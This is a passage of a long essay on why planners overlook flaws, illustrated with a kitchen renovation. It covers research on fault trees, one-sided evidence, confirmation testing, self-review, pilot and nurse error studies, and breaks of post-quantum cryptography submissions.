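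*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* offers an explanation that does not involve memory. People given a list of possible events seem to start by dividing the probability equally among them, and then adjust too little. Each event starts at about 14 percent on a list of seven and 25 percent on a list of four. Removing events from the list would therefore raise the estimates for the rest, even among people who remembered everything that was removed.

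Equal sharing can explain only part of the drop in the car data. The full tree has seven entries, so with equal shares the catch-all and the three branches later deleted would get 57 percent between them. The shortened tree has four entries, so the catch-all, which now has to cover the deleted branches, would get 25 percent. A person who only shared equally would therefore show a drop of 32 points. The students' drops were 33 and 38 points, and they were clearly not sharing equally, since they gave the battery five times as much as mischief.

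The way a fault tree divides up causes is probably part of why people miss what it leaves out. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people rated a branch as more important when the tree showed it as two branches, but that adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects. If reminding people of causes were all that mattered, the added detail should have had a larger effect.

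*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who had to give more reasons for a failure assigned a smaller share to "all other problems". They apparently took the difficulty of finding the extra reasons as a sign that other problems were uncommon. Further experiments found this mainly in people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled. A family that struggles to think of a tenth thing that could go wrong with a kitchen may therefore conclude that there are about nine in total, when the difficulty shows only that the family knows little about kitchens.

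### Ten steps at 95 percent

Suppose the renovation has ten steps, each with a 95 percent chance of going right, and trouble with one step doesn't make trouble with another more likely. The chance that all ten go right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If there is also a 20 percent chance that something missing from the list, such as asbestos, stops the work, the chance that nothing goes wrong falls to 0.60 × 0.8, or about 48 percent.

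People tend to overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen, even when they know every event involved. In Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), people chose between betting that they would draw a red marble from a bag that was half red and betting that they would draw red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, though the chance of seven reds is 48 percent, compared with 50 percent for the single draw. They seem to focus on the 90 percent chance of each draw and neglect how many draws have to succeed.

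A shortened list can lead people to underestimate the trouble it leaves out. If the family discounts the unlisted trouble as heavily as the students discounted theirs, it will treat a 20 percent risk as about 5 percent and put its chance of success at 57 percent. It can then spend weeks improving the ten steps it knows about. Raising each of them from 95 to 99 percent would raise the chance that all ten work from 60 to 90 percent, which is well worth having. But the plan's true chance of success would be 72 percent, and it could not go above 80 even if every listed step were certain to work.

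The 60 percent figure assumes that the ten steps, each with a 5 percent chance of failure, are independent. If one unreliable builder is behind all ten, they may go right or wrong together, and the chance that all ten succeed could be as high as 95 percent. It can't fall below 50 percent, because the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the ten 5 percent chances. Many steps can also go wrong without ruining a kitchen. A late delivery might only delay the work by three days, so the chance of ending up with a usable kitchen is higher than the chance that every step goes right.

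### Half of the arguments

A plan can also leave out a reason not to do the thing at all. *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 1,261 Americans read an article about a fictional school whose water was running out. The school could merge with another or stay separate and hope for rain. A control group of 252 people read three points for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. About 500 people read only the points for merging and the neutral one, and about 500 others read only the points for staying separate and the neutral one.

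People in every group thought they knew enough. They rated whether their information was sufficient, relevant, important, believable and trustworthy, and the average rating was the same for those given four points as for those given seven. All three groups also felt equally competent to decide, averaging 0.80 or 0.81 out of 1. But 55 percent of the control group recommended a merger, compared with roughly 88 percent of those who had read only the arguments for it and 23 percent of those who had read only the arguments against. Both one-sided groups expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them.

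People who had seen one side were also slightly more confident in their recommendation, at 71 out of 100 against 65 in the control group. Half of them then read the arguments they had missed. Their confidence fell from 71 to 67, and their support for merging ended at 52 percent, close to the control group's. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected people to keep their first opinions. They think people changed their minds easily because the school was imaginary and no one felt strongly about it. An earlier version of the experiment had given similar results.

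It is easy to read too much into this finding. Participants could not have known that arguments had been withheld from them, as Gehlbach and colleagues concede, so it is hard to call their failure to notice a mistake. The adequacy rating covers five qualities, and four honest points about a school can be just as relevant and trustworthy as seven. Even seven points were not full information, since someone who really had to close a school would want to know much more. Participants also had some sense that there was more to know, rating their lingering questions at around 50 out of 100 and their curiosity to read a second article at 70.

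The higher confidence also has a simple explanation. The one-sided groups had less information, but it all supported the same conclusion, while the control group had three arguments on each side. It is reasonable to feel surer when all the arguments agree, if you have no reason to suspect that someone selected them. To test whether having less information makes people surer, the experiment would have needed a group that read half of the arguments, balanced between the two sides.

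People can neglect missing information even when they know it is missing. In *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996), people predicted the outcome of legal disputes after reading one side's arguments or both. Those who read one side knew that the other side had arguments too, and they could have worked out much of what those were. They still leaned towards the side they had read, and they were more confident than people who had read both. Asking them to rate the strength of the other side's case reduced the bias but did not remove it. A family that has heard only from the kitchen showroom is in a similar position, since it knows that the showroom wants to sell kitchens.

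Daniel Kahneman used this experiment in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) to illustrate what he called "what you see is all there is". He argued that the mind quickly builds the best story it can from the information available, and that people's confidence depends on how coherent the story is and little on how much evidence supports it.

The phrase is memorable, and he applied it to a wide range of errors, but it does not fully explain the car experiment. If the students had considered only what they saw, the catch-all would not have grown when branches were removed, yet it nearly doubled in one group and tripled in the other. The phrase also does not distinguish between people forgetting the missing causes, dividing probability equally, and drawing conclusions from how hard it is to think of more causes. Those possibilities call for different remedies. A list of common faults helps someone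 who has forgotten the starter motor, but someone who divides probability equally would do the same with a longer list. The claim about coherence is more useful because it could turn out false. It predicts that people will be surer after three arguments that agree than after six that conflict, which is what happened with the school.

### Steps that are on the list and still have gaps

The family's plan lists "fit cabinets", but the family may not know what fitting a cabinet involves. People are also poor judges of whether they have this kind of knowledge.

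Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this problem the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They taught people a seven-point scale of understanding, with a crossbow as the example. Someone at the bottom can say little more than what a crossbow is for, while someone at the top can explain how all its parts work together. People then rated how well they understood everyday devices, including zips, flush toilets, cylinder locks and speedometers. They rated themselves again after writing out step by step how a few of these worked, and once more after answering a question that required real understanding, such as how to pick a cylinder lock. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and reassessed how much they had known before.

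People rated their understanding lower after trying to write the explanation and lower again after the test question, a total drop of about one point on the seven-point scale. After reading the expert's account, they rated their new understanding higher, so the exercise had not simply put them in a gloomy mood.

Rozenblit and Keil then tried the same routine with other kinds of knowledge. Ratings dropped much less, or not at all, when people had to name capital cities, describe how to do something such as baking biscuits, or retell the plot of a film. People mostly overrated their knowledge of how things work. The researchers suggest this is partly because people can see a device's parts, such as the teeth and slider of a zip, and think they already know what they would have to work out by looking. People also seldom have to explain how a zip works, so they seldom find out that they can't.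 By this reasoning, a family that has tiled a bathroom itself should have a fair idea of what it doesn't know about tiling, but is more likely to misjudge what it knows about the drains, which it uses every day and has never had to explain.

A change in a rating is weak evidence, since people may lower theirs after a poor attempt just because they feel they should. Rebecca Lawson (2006), in *The Science of Cycology*, tested the knowledge directly by asking people to complete a sketch of a bicycle. Many drew the chain around both wheels, or joined the wheels with a bar that would have made steering impossible. Regular cyclists did better, but some made the same kinds of mistakes.

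Other researchers have replicated the drop in ratings, but not the shift towards moderate opinions that was reported with it. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, asked people to explain step by step how a policy they favoured or opposed would work. Their ratings of their own understanding fell, and their opinions became more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran three replications with more than a thousand people in total. Participants again reported understanding less after trying to explain, but their opinions were as extreme as before. A planner who discovers they can't explain part of a plan may like the plan just as much afterwards.

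It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from people finding particular gaps in what they know. For *Broad Effects of Shallow Understanding* (2023), Ethan Meyers, Derek Koehler and colleagues had people explain one thing and then rate their understanding of others. After trying to explain how a zip works, people reported knowing less about how snow forms, though they had discovered nothing new about snow. At least some of the drop must therefore be a general loss of confidence, or a stricter idea of what counts as understanding, and neither shows people a flaw in any particular step.

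If the family writes out every step of "fit cabinets" and becomes less sure about the whole kitchen, the step where they got stuck is a better guide to the plan's weak points than their general doubt. If nobody can say what the screws go into once the old plaster is off, that is now a known unknown, and the family can ask a builder about it.

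## How liking an idea changes the way people judge it

Suppose the family has not yet decided whether to knock through the wall or keep the two rooms and refit the old kitchen. After a visit to a showroom, it leans slightly towards knocking through. Over the next fortnight it talks to an electrician, an estate agent, a neighbour and the tiler. What each of them says supports both plans about equally, so the family should be no surer at the end of the fortnight than at the start, but it will probably be a good deal surer that it should knock through.

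Psychologists call the cause information distortion, which means judging new information as more favourable to the leading option than it is. Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025), in *When deciding creates overconfidence*, describe it as a loop. A slight preference makes neutral information look favourable, which raises confidence, and the higher confidence makes the next piece of neutral information look even better.

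To see how far the loop could carry the family, suppose it starts out 60 percent sure that knocking through is the better plan, which is odds of 3 to 2. Neutral news should not change those odds. But the family already leans towards knocking through, so it hears the electrician's remarks as mildly encouraging and raises the odds by 20 percent. Because it grows surer each time, it raises them by 25 percent after hearing from the estate agent, 30 percent after the neighbour and 35 percent after the tiler. The odds are now nearly 4 to 1, so the family is about 80 percent sure, although it has learned nothing that favours either plan.

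Boyle and colleagues trace distortion to people's wish for their beliefs to agree with one another. When people prefer a plan and get news that doesn't support it, they can resolve the conflict by changing either their preference or their reading of the news. They usually change their reading. Strong enough bad news does make them switch to another plan, but they may then start distorting news in favour of that one.

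In earlier experiments, distortion averaged about 15 percent of the maximum possible among physicians and auditors, 20 percent among sales representatives and 31 percent among people acting as jurors.

### Entrepreneurs and a laundry additive

Boyle and colleagues asked volunteers at networking meetings for entrepreneurs in Korea and the United States to accept or reject a hypothetical venture, either a laundry additive that removes the smell of sweat from sportswear or a furniture coating made from corn. After an enthusiastic introduction, the entrepreneurs read four short passages that the researchers had pretested and rewritten until they favoured neither choice. In the passage on production, for example, they read that the additive would cost about 17 percent more than leading brands, but that people who buy expensive sports gear might not mind.

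After each passage, the entrepreneurs rated how attractive that information alone made the venture, from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral. They also estimated the chance that they would commit to the venture. A rating of 7 counted as a distortion of plus 2 if the person was leaning towards accepting, and minus 2 if they were leaning towards rejecting.

Distortion averaged 1.43 out of a possible 4. Average confidence rose from 31 to 53 on a scale from 0 (no leaning either way) to 100 (certainty), which is roughly like going from 66 to 77 percent sure. People who were more confident before reading a passage distorted it more, and people who distorted more gained more confidence. The evidence for the second link, which is the new part of the argument, was much weaker.

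The entrepreneurs also could not tell how biased they were. Boyle and colleagues asked 48 of them how biased they had been, and their answers had no relation to how much distortion they had shown. Those who admitted to bias were no more biased than those who didn't.

The study is small, and the researchers excluded 31 of the 99 entrepreneurs who finished the task, some for more than one reason. Eight had never leaned either way, fifteen had found the venture unrealistic, and twelve had been completely certain after reading only the introduction, even though they could see there were more pages. The remaining 68 had nothing at stake, and 20 of them made a final decision that contradicted the preference they had just stated. They also gave their final confidence rating on a different scale from the first, and only after they had been made to choose, so having to choose may account for some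 of the rise in confidence.

The design has another problem. A passage that is neutral for most readers might be real good news to someone who has run a sports shop, and that person might lean towards accepting for the same reason. Their ratings would look distorted even though the person was only well informed.

An earlier experiment, reported in *The Value of Task Conflict to Group Decisions* (Boyle, Hanlon and Russo, 2011), deals with part of this problem because the researchers gave members of four-person groups a preference for one of two investments. Groups whose members preferred different investments showed less bias than people deciding alone, and groups without such a split showed more. Bias was close to zero until a group agreed, and then rose steadily. The researchers could not check which investment was better, so they measured how fairly each group treated the information, not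 how well it chose. By this evidence, a couple who both want the wall gone are likely to judge the electrician's news less fairly than either of them would alone.

### Testing the cases you expect to pass

Unlike the entrepreneurs, who had no say in what they read, planners also choose what to look for. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) reports a much-copied experiment on how people do this. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. Six students got it right first time, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced a rule.

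One nineteen-year-old tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four fitted Wason's rule, and she announced that each number had to be two more than the last. When Wason said this was wrong, she tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99, which also fitted, and announced that the middle number had to be the average of the other two. Her next guess was equal gaps between the numbers, which is almost the same rule. After 17 minutes she tried 1, 4, 9 and found the rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order.

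Students who got the rule right first time had tried an average of eight sets before announcing it, while those who got it wrong had tried fewer than four. Even after students heard that their rule was wrong, just over half of the next sets they chose still fitted it. Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a problem doesn't look scientific.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, gave a kinder explanation. They called the students' method a positive test strategy, which means trying cases that you expect to fit your rule. It fails on Wason's problem because his rule was that the numbers go up, so a student who thinks they must go up by two will never hear "no" from a positive test. To find the mistake, the student has to try a set that breaks their own rule, such as 2, 4, 7. But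 if Wason's rule had been "three even numbers", the positive test 1, 3, 5 would have exposed the mistake at once.

Positive tests are often the best way to find out that you are wrong. Suppose that 1,000 builders work in the region and 100 of them reliably finish on time. The family guesses that these are the 100 members of a trade association. In fact 60 of the members finish on time, and so do 40 of the 900 non-members. Looking up a member's record has a 40 percent chance of showing the guess to be wrong, while looking up a non-member's has a chance of 4.4 percent. In general, if the guess picks out about as many cases as really have the property, and *p* is their share of all cases, then

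chance that a positive test refutes the guess = (1 − *p*) / *p* × chance that a negative test does

Here *p* is 0.1, so a positive test is nine times as likely as a negative one to refute the guess. Positive testing is therefore sensible when the property is rare and the guess is about the right size. In Wason's problem the guess was far too small. If you choose three numbers from a wide range, about a sixth of the possible sets go up, but hardly any go up in steps of exactly two.

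Klayman and Ha give an example of a guess that is too narrow, in which a manufacturer believes that television commercials are the way to sell its products, when any visual medium would work. If the manufacturer only ever tries television, its commercials will sell products, but it will never find out that magazines would too. A planner with a false assumption has the opposite problem, because the plan treats something as safe that isn't. Checking the wall that the family expects to be safe is a positive test, and it would reveal the mistake. So positive testing doesn't explain why the family is wrong about the wall. The family either didn't check it or interpreted the result too favorably.

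People also seem to test an idea differently when it is their own. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students consistently tried to disprove hypotheses that they only had to assess, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with the hypotheses.

### Your own argument, from a stranger

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, found a way to have people judge their own arguments without realizing the arguments were theirs. They used a method from research on choice blindness, in which experimenters change a person's answer without telling them and see whether they notice. In an earlier study, people rated their agreement with moral statements, and the experimenters secretly reversed some of the answers. More than half of the participants often missed the switch and gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had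 first said.

In Trouche and colleagues' first experiment, 237 Americans solved five short logic problems online, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their answer and a different answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. On the fourth problem the reminder was false. The researchers told people who had answered wrongly that they had given the right answer, and told people who had answered correctly that they had given a common wrong one. The other participant's answer and argument were really each person's own.

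Among the 108 people who did not report noticing, 56 percent rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when it supported a wrong answer (66 percent) than when it supported the right one (41 percent). As a result, 42 people who had been wrong ended up right, and 18 who had been right ended up wrong.

This improvement might have come just from a second look at the same problem, so a second experiment, with 174 people, added a stage. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then had to justify it and could change it. Most kept it, and they were about as likely to keep a wrong answer as a right one. They judged their argument more accurately only when it seemed to come from a stranger. This time, 58 percent of those who hadn't noticed the argument was their own rejected it, including 69 percent of those who had been wrong and 43 percent of those who had been right.

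When the researchers described the trick at the end of the first experiment, 53 percent of participants said they had spotted it, so the 56 percent figure describes fewer than half of the participants. Some of the 53 percent were probably mistaken or unwilling to admit they had been fooled, because only 32 percent of them (17 percent of all participants) could say which problem had been altered, and a few of those may have guessed. Excluding everyone who said they had noticed was the cautious choice, since it makes it likely that the rest really were fooled. But people who had answered correctly were more likely than the others to say they had noticed (64 percent against 41), so those who remained were weaker at the problem than the group as a whole.

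Some people may also have rejected the argument without scrutinising it. Rejecting it meant keeping the answer they believed was theirs, so they may simply have been loyal to that answer. Loyalty alone can't explain why people rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. However, people with a bad argument also saw the correct answer presented as their own, and some may have recognised that it was correct without finding anything wrong with the argument. The experiment shows that people judge the same words differently when they believe they hold another view, but it doesn't show how much of the change comes from scrutiny.

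### Owners, inventors and circus performers

Outside the laboratory, researchers can seldom make someone's idea look like a stranger's, but they can ask people to rate both. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. On average, the owners put their own chance of success at 8.1 out of 10 and the chance of "any business like yours" at 5.9. A third gave themselves 10 out of 10. Sixty-eight percent thought their odds were better than those of similar businesses, and 5 percent thought they were worse.

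Earlier studies had found that between 50 and 71 percent of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. This comparison is a little unfair to the owners, since selling a business can be a success, and half of the owners had already lasted a year or more. Their optimism is harder to excuse because it had almost nothing to do with their preparation. Nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, including education, experience and starting capital, together explained about 1 percent of the differences in how the owners rated their chances.

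Cooper and colleagues surveyed people who had already bought or started their business, most of whom had put in at least $10,000. The researchers suggest that people talk up a choice after making it to reassure themselves. Distorted judgment before the choice could have produced the same answers, and a survey taken afterwards can't distinguish the two explanations.

In *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, Thomas Åstebro and other researchers studied independent inventors who had received highly reliable advice to give up on an idea. Despite the advice, 29 percent kept spending money on the idea and 51 percent kept spending time on it. Optimists spent 166 percent more than pessimists, and people who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. Overconfidence in their own judgement made no difference. Adomdza (2004) studied inventors advised by a Canadian agency and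 found that the more time they had spent on an invention, the more likely they were to discount advice to stop.

Carrying on may still be a reasonable gamble for some inventors. *The Return to Independent Invention* covers 1,091 inventions, of which between 7 and 9 percent reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60 percent lost money and six returned more than 1,400 percent. The average return on the whole set was 11.4 percent, so an inventor might persist because they like long shots, while understanding the odds. That is harder to believe of inventors who had been told their idea was bad, because some classes of invention that could be identified in advance had higher returns.

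*Balancing on the Creative High-Wire* (Berg, 2016) compared how well people judge their own ideas and other people's. In the study, 339 circus professionals, some of them creators and others managers who chose acts for shows, predicted how audiences would respond to videos of new acts. According to Lee's (2016) summary for Stanford's business school, each person watched ten videos, and the responses of more than 13,000 audience members showed whose predictions were right. Creators judged their peers' acts more accurately than managers did, mainly because managers undervalued unusual ones. But creators overestimated how well their own acts would do.

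These creators had good judgement, but it failed them on their own work. Most of the managers had once been creators, so their errors probably don't come from a lack of talent. In a follow-up experiment, Berg randomly assigned people either to think up product ideas or to write criteria for judging them. Those who had thought up ideas were more likely to pick the best of four new products, none of which was theirs.

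Liking an idea doesn't always mean overrating it, though. In five experiments, Berg (2019) had people rank their own rough ideas before developing them, and they tended to rank the one with the most potential too low. This is consistent with the circus result, because people can overrate all of their ideas and still put them in the wrong order. So the option the family likes most may not be the best one it came up with.

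### Is one-sided reasoning a fault?

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier, who worked on the logic-problem experiments, and Dan Sperber have argued that it is not. In their view, reasoning works best in a conversation between people who disagree. Opening with a weak argument is then sensible, because finding the best one takes effort and the other person will soon point out what is wrong with it. Being strict with other people's arguments is also sensible, since accepting a misleading one could do harm. Together, one person's lazy argument and the other's careful criticism may lead both to a good answer.

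The results on logic problems fit this account well, as do the groups that judged information fairly as long as their members disagreed. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) also cite research in which teams made better decisions when their members started with different preferences. These findings support the practical part of the account, that people reason better against an opponent, but they do not test the claim that reasoning developed for the sake of argument.

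Planners often have no one arguing against them. A couple who both want a new kitchen will offer each other poorly thought-out arguments and no criticism. The groups whose members all agreed were more biased than people working alone. The theory predicts this bias, but knowing why it happens does not solve the couple's problem.

Having an opponent is not always enough either. Half of the inventors carried on working after getting an informed objection. Disagreement also does not reliably help a team. *The paradox of team conflict revisited*, which combines the results of many studies, reports that teams with more disagreement about their task performed worse on average, though this varied widely between situations. Some of those teams may have argued because they were already doing badly.

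Logic problems suit debate unusually well, because people can recognise the correct answer once somebody explains it. Even so, about four in ten of the people who had been right rejected their own correct argument. The family's electrician and estate agent can't settle the matter with a proof, so a confident person may hold out for longer, and a good plan may lose to a stubborn critic.

An opponent can also object only to problems they know about. A relative who has never heard of asbestos in floor tiles could argue against the plan all evening without mentioning it, so an outside reviewer's knowledge matters as well as which side they are on.

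## Why people miss errors when they check their own work

Before starting work, the family checks both sheets of its plan line by line, adds up the costs again and finds that it has counted the cabinet handles twice. It misses the asbestos, because noticing that flaw takes the same knowledge that would have prevented it. Nobody in the family knows that floor tiles can contain asbestos, so nobody put a test in the plan, and nobody thinks of one while checking.

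People also judge their own arguments leniently, but that is a separate problem. Even a family looking for reasons to drop its plan would overlook the tiles when reading it.

### A plan with a hundred parts

A planner who lacks knowledge in an area may introduce more flaws there and also find fewer of them when she checks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan covers 100 areas, such as wiring, drains and permits, and the planner lacks the relevant knowledge in 20 of them. She introduces a flaw in half of those 20 areas and in 5 percent of the other 80, which makes 10 flaws in the first group and 4 in the second. If her check finds 10 percent of the flaws in areas she doesn't understand and 90 percent in areas she does, she finds on average 1 of the 10 and 3.6 of the 4. That is 4.6 of 14 flaws, or 33 percent.

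Now an outside reviewer, someone who did not make the plan, checks it too. He is no cleverer than the planner. He also lacks knowledge in 20 areas out of 100, and he checks exactly as well as she does, but his gaps have nothing to do with hers. For any flaw in the plan, there is an 80 percent chance that he has the knowledge to see it, so the share he finds is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The planner checks as well as the reviewer does, and would also find 74 percent of the flaws in a stranger's plan. She does badly on her own plan because 10 of its 14 flaws are in the areas she knows least about, and her ignorance caused them. If her flaws were spread evenly over all 100 areas, as typing errors might be, she would find 74 percent of them too.

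Her check will also reassure her when it shouldn't. Most of the flaws she finds are in areas she understands. If she knows from experience that she catches nine in ten flaws there, she will infer from finding four or five that perhaps half a flaw is left, when more than nine are.

A reviewer with the same training as the planner may have the same gaps in knowledge. If so, the reviewer also finds 33 percent of the errors.

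| Who checks the plan | Flaws found, out of 14 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The planner | 4.6 | 33% |
| The planner, twice | 5.9 | 42% |
| A reviewer with all the same gaps | 4.6 | 33% |
| A reviewer who shares half of the planner's gaps | 8.2 | 59% |
| A reviewer with independent gaps | 10.4 | 74% |
| The planner, then a reviewer with independent gaps | 11.6 | 83% |

The figure for checking twice is generous because it assumes that the second look is completely independent of the first. An architect who asks a partner from the same college to check the drawings can't expect the two of them together to do much better than that 42 percent.

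These results depend heavily on the assumption that people find only 10 percent of the flaws in areas they don't understand. If the figure were 60 percent, the planner would find 69 percent of her own flaws and the outside reviewer 84 percent, so a second opinion would help much less. It therefore matters how much worse people are at catching errors that come from not understanding something.

### Slips and mistakes

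Researchers who study accidents distinguish slips, where someone intends the right thing but does something else, from mistakes, where someone does what they intended but intended the wrong thing. Counting the handles twice is a slip, and taking down the wall without a beam is a mistake. People should find slips easier to catch, because the result of a slip doesn't match what they meant to do, while the result of a mistake does.

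David Woods (1984) watched experienced crews from nuclear power stations handle simulated emergencies. The crews corrected many of their errors in carrying out a response, but none of their errors in diagnosing what was wrong with the plant. Only people new to the problem noticed the diagnostic errors. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, call this fixation. A crew's first diagnosis usually fits the evidence available at the time, and the crew goes wrong when it discounts new evidence or explains it away.

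Fixation differs somewhat from the problem in the hundred-part plan. Woods and Cook stress that fixated people often have all the knowledge they need, and that the right answer seems obvious to them as soon as someone points it out. They call knowledge that people have but don't call to mind "inert". Inert knowledge doesn't help people check their own work, but an outside reviewer who knows no more than the crew can still be useful because he didn't sit through the first ten minutes.

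Laboratory studies have compared how often people catch different kinds of errors in their own work. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) describes an experiment by Allwood (1984) in which 16 people solved two statistics problems while thinking aloud. They caught 87 percent of their errors in execution, such as getting a sum wrong, but only 52 percent of their errors in choosing a method. In an experiment by Rizzo and colleagues (1987), 16 people searching a database made 1,277 errors and caught 86 percent of them. In one version of the task, they missed 32 percent of the errors that came from not understanding the problem and 5 percent of their slips, but in the other version the figures were similar, at 18 and 16 percent.

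So the direction is right, but 52 percent is far above 10 percent. Statistics problems and databases give people a lot of feedback, because a wrong method often produces a silly answer or no answer, while a kitchen plan on two sheets of paper gives none until the work starts.

Alexander's own study, published in 2000 with Nadine Sarter, used 245 reports that airline pilots had filed with a confidential American safety scheme. Where it was clear who caught the error, the pilot who made it did so in 24 percent of cases, an air traffic controller in 53 percent, and the other pilot in most of the rest. Pilots caught 14 percent of their own slips and 19 percent of their own mistakes, a difference that could easily be chance.

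This is weak evidence against the idea, for a reason Alexander gives. Pilots tend to file these reports to gain immunity after a controller has seen them break a rule. A captain who means to set 8,000 feet, enters 3,000 by mistake and corrects it a second later has nothing to report. The database therefore contains mostly slips that pilots did not correct in time, so the 24 percent is not the share of all errors that pilots catch.

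She also divided the mistakes into two kinds, although there were only 53 in total. In the first kind, pilots applied a familiar rule where it didn't fit. One captain was waiting for the automatic voice that calls out the last few feet before landing, not realising that it stays silent if the aircraft descends too fast, and he landed very hard. Pilots caught 3 of 29 errors like this. In the second kind, pilots were improvising because they had no rule for the situation, and they caught 12 of 24. Alexander's explanation is that people who are improvising feel unsure and keep looking for signs that something has gone wrong, while people with a trusted rule do not. The improvising pilots knew there was something they didn't know, but the captain had no idea he was missing anything.

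Controllers catch so many errors partly because they know both what the instruction was and where the aircraft is. A pilot who mishears the altitude in an instruction won't find the mistake by checking the instruments, because they will show the altitude the pilot believes is correct.

People can miss nearly all their own errors when nobody else is watching. Alexander describes a 1962 hospital study in which an observer saw nine nurses make 93 medication errors, most often by leaving out a dose. The nurses noticed none of them. The investigators estimated that the hospital had about 51,000 such errors a year, but staff had filed 36 reports.

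Writers may also miss errors because they know what a sentence is supposed to say, and so read the word they meant instead of the one on the page. Daneman and Stainton (1993), in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, found that students missed more errors in their own essays than in someone else's. Betty Ann Levy (1983) found that people proofread a passage better when they had already read it, so having seen a text before doesn't explain why the students did worse on their own essays. Writers who spell well can still miss their own typing errors, so self-checking can fail even in areas the checker understands.

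### Cryptographers and their own designs

Cryptographers routinely ask strangers to find flaws in their plans. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for encryption and signature systems that would withstand quantum computers, and a year later it posted 69 complete submissions. The designers knew that rivals would attack their work in public, so they had good reason to look hard for flaws first. Some designs still lasted only days. Bernstein and Lange (2020), in *Crypto horror stories*, count 8 of the 69 as attacked by the end of 2017.

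Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, followed all 69 submissions. He counted a submission as broken if someone had publicly shown that its smallest version was easier to crack than AES-128, a standard cipher that NIST had set as the minimum. Where the evidence was unclear, he counted the submission as unbroken. Outsiders broke 21 during the first round of review and 12 of the remaining 48 later, for a total of 33, or 48 percent. In about 20 cases someone had demonstrated the attack in practice, and the attack on a system called Edon-K recovered the secret in less than a minute.

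Nobody recorded how many flaws the designers found and fixed before they submitted, so the 48 percent can't show how well designers check their own work. The outsiders also outnumbered every team and had years to work. With that advantage, they would find flaws in many designs even if each designer were as good a checker as each outsider. The first few days are better evidence, because the outsiders had less time than the designers and still found what the designers had missed. This is roughly what the hundred-part plan would lead us to expect. When many people with different gaps in their knowledge read the same design, one of them is likely to know what the designers didn't.

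Reviewers in the contest also shared a gap. Four of the submissions that survived the first round relied on the same branch of mathematics, and one attack broke all four. NIST's experts had reviewed them and chosen them for the second round. Of the 28 submissions NIST chose, 10 were later broken, compared with 2 of the 20 unbroken ones it passed over. Bernstein calculates that picking at random would do this badly less than one time in a hundred. He adds that his calculation treats the breaks as unrelated, which they weren't, and that NIST's approval may have drawn more attackers to the designs it chose. NIST advanced one system, SIKE, to the fourth round a few weeks before two teams published attacks on it. One of the attacks took about ten minutes on a single processor core.

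Bernstein is not neutral, since he entered the contest and has criticised NIST for years. But he published his data and his reasons for each classification, and he checked them against someone else's list.

His count stops on 1 November 2023, so 33 is best treated as a minimum. In *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a post on the cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein points to faster attacks published in October and December 2025 and February 2026 on the family of designs that NIST relied on most. Each is claimed to cut the attacker's work by a modest factor, and none is a break by his 2023 standard. He also discusses FrodoKEM, which had a reputation as the most conservative design in that family. Its designers had written that its security levels met their targets "with a large margin". Bernstein disproved one of their official claims, and they revised the system.

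Dilithium, a signature system that NIST later made a standard, came with two official programs, and both contained the same bug. The system needs a long stream of secret random numbers, but the programs used each number twice in a row, which could reveal the secret key. Bernstein (2026) points out in *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* that the faulty programs passed the tests that came with the submission. The Dilithium team learned of the bug from an outsider, Peter Pessl. Bernstein shows that a programmer could cause it by copying a line of code and forgetting to change one index. When he put the same bug into the current version, he could forge signatures after one second of computing on a laptop.

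The team didn't catch this error, even though it was a slip rather than a gap in anyone's understanding. Signatures made by the faulty programs looked valid, so as far as the programmers could see, the result matched what they had intended. Having two programs didn't help because both had the bug.

Public review can miss serious flaws too. In May 2026, NIST moved nine systems into the third round of a separate contest for more signature systems (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2026, *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*). One was HAWK, which many people saw as the successor to a design NIST had already selected, according to the slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). HAWK was out by 29 July. Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026) describes how an AI model made by Anthropic helped to find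 a flaw that broke it. HAWK's designers and two rounds of human reviewers had all missed the flaw. They had plenty of time, so it is at least plausible that they all had the same blind spot.

### The Dunning–Kruger effect

The best-known version of the shared-knowledge idea is about people who are generally bad at something. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that the skills needed to give a right answer are often the same ones needed to recognise one, so people without those skills make mistakes and also fail to notice them.

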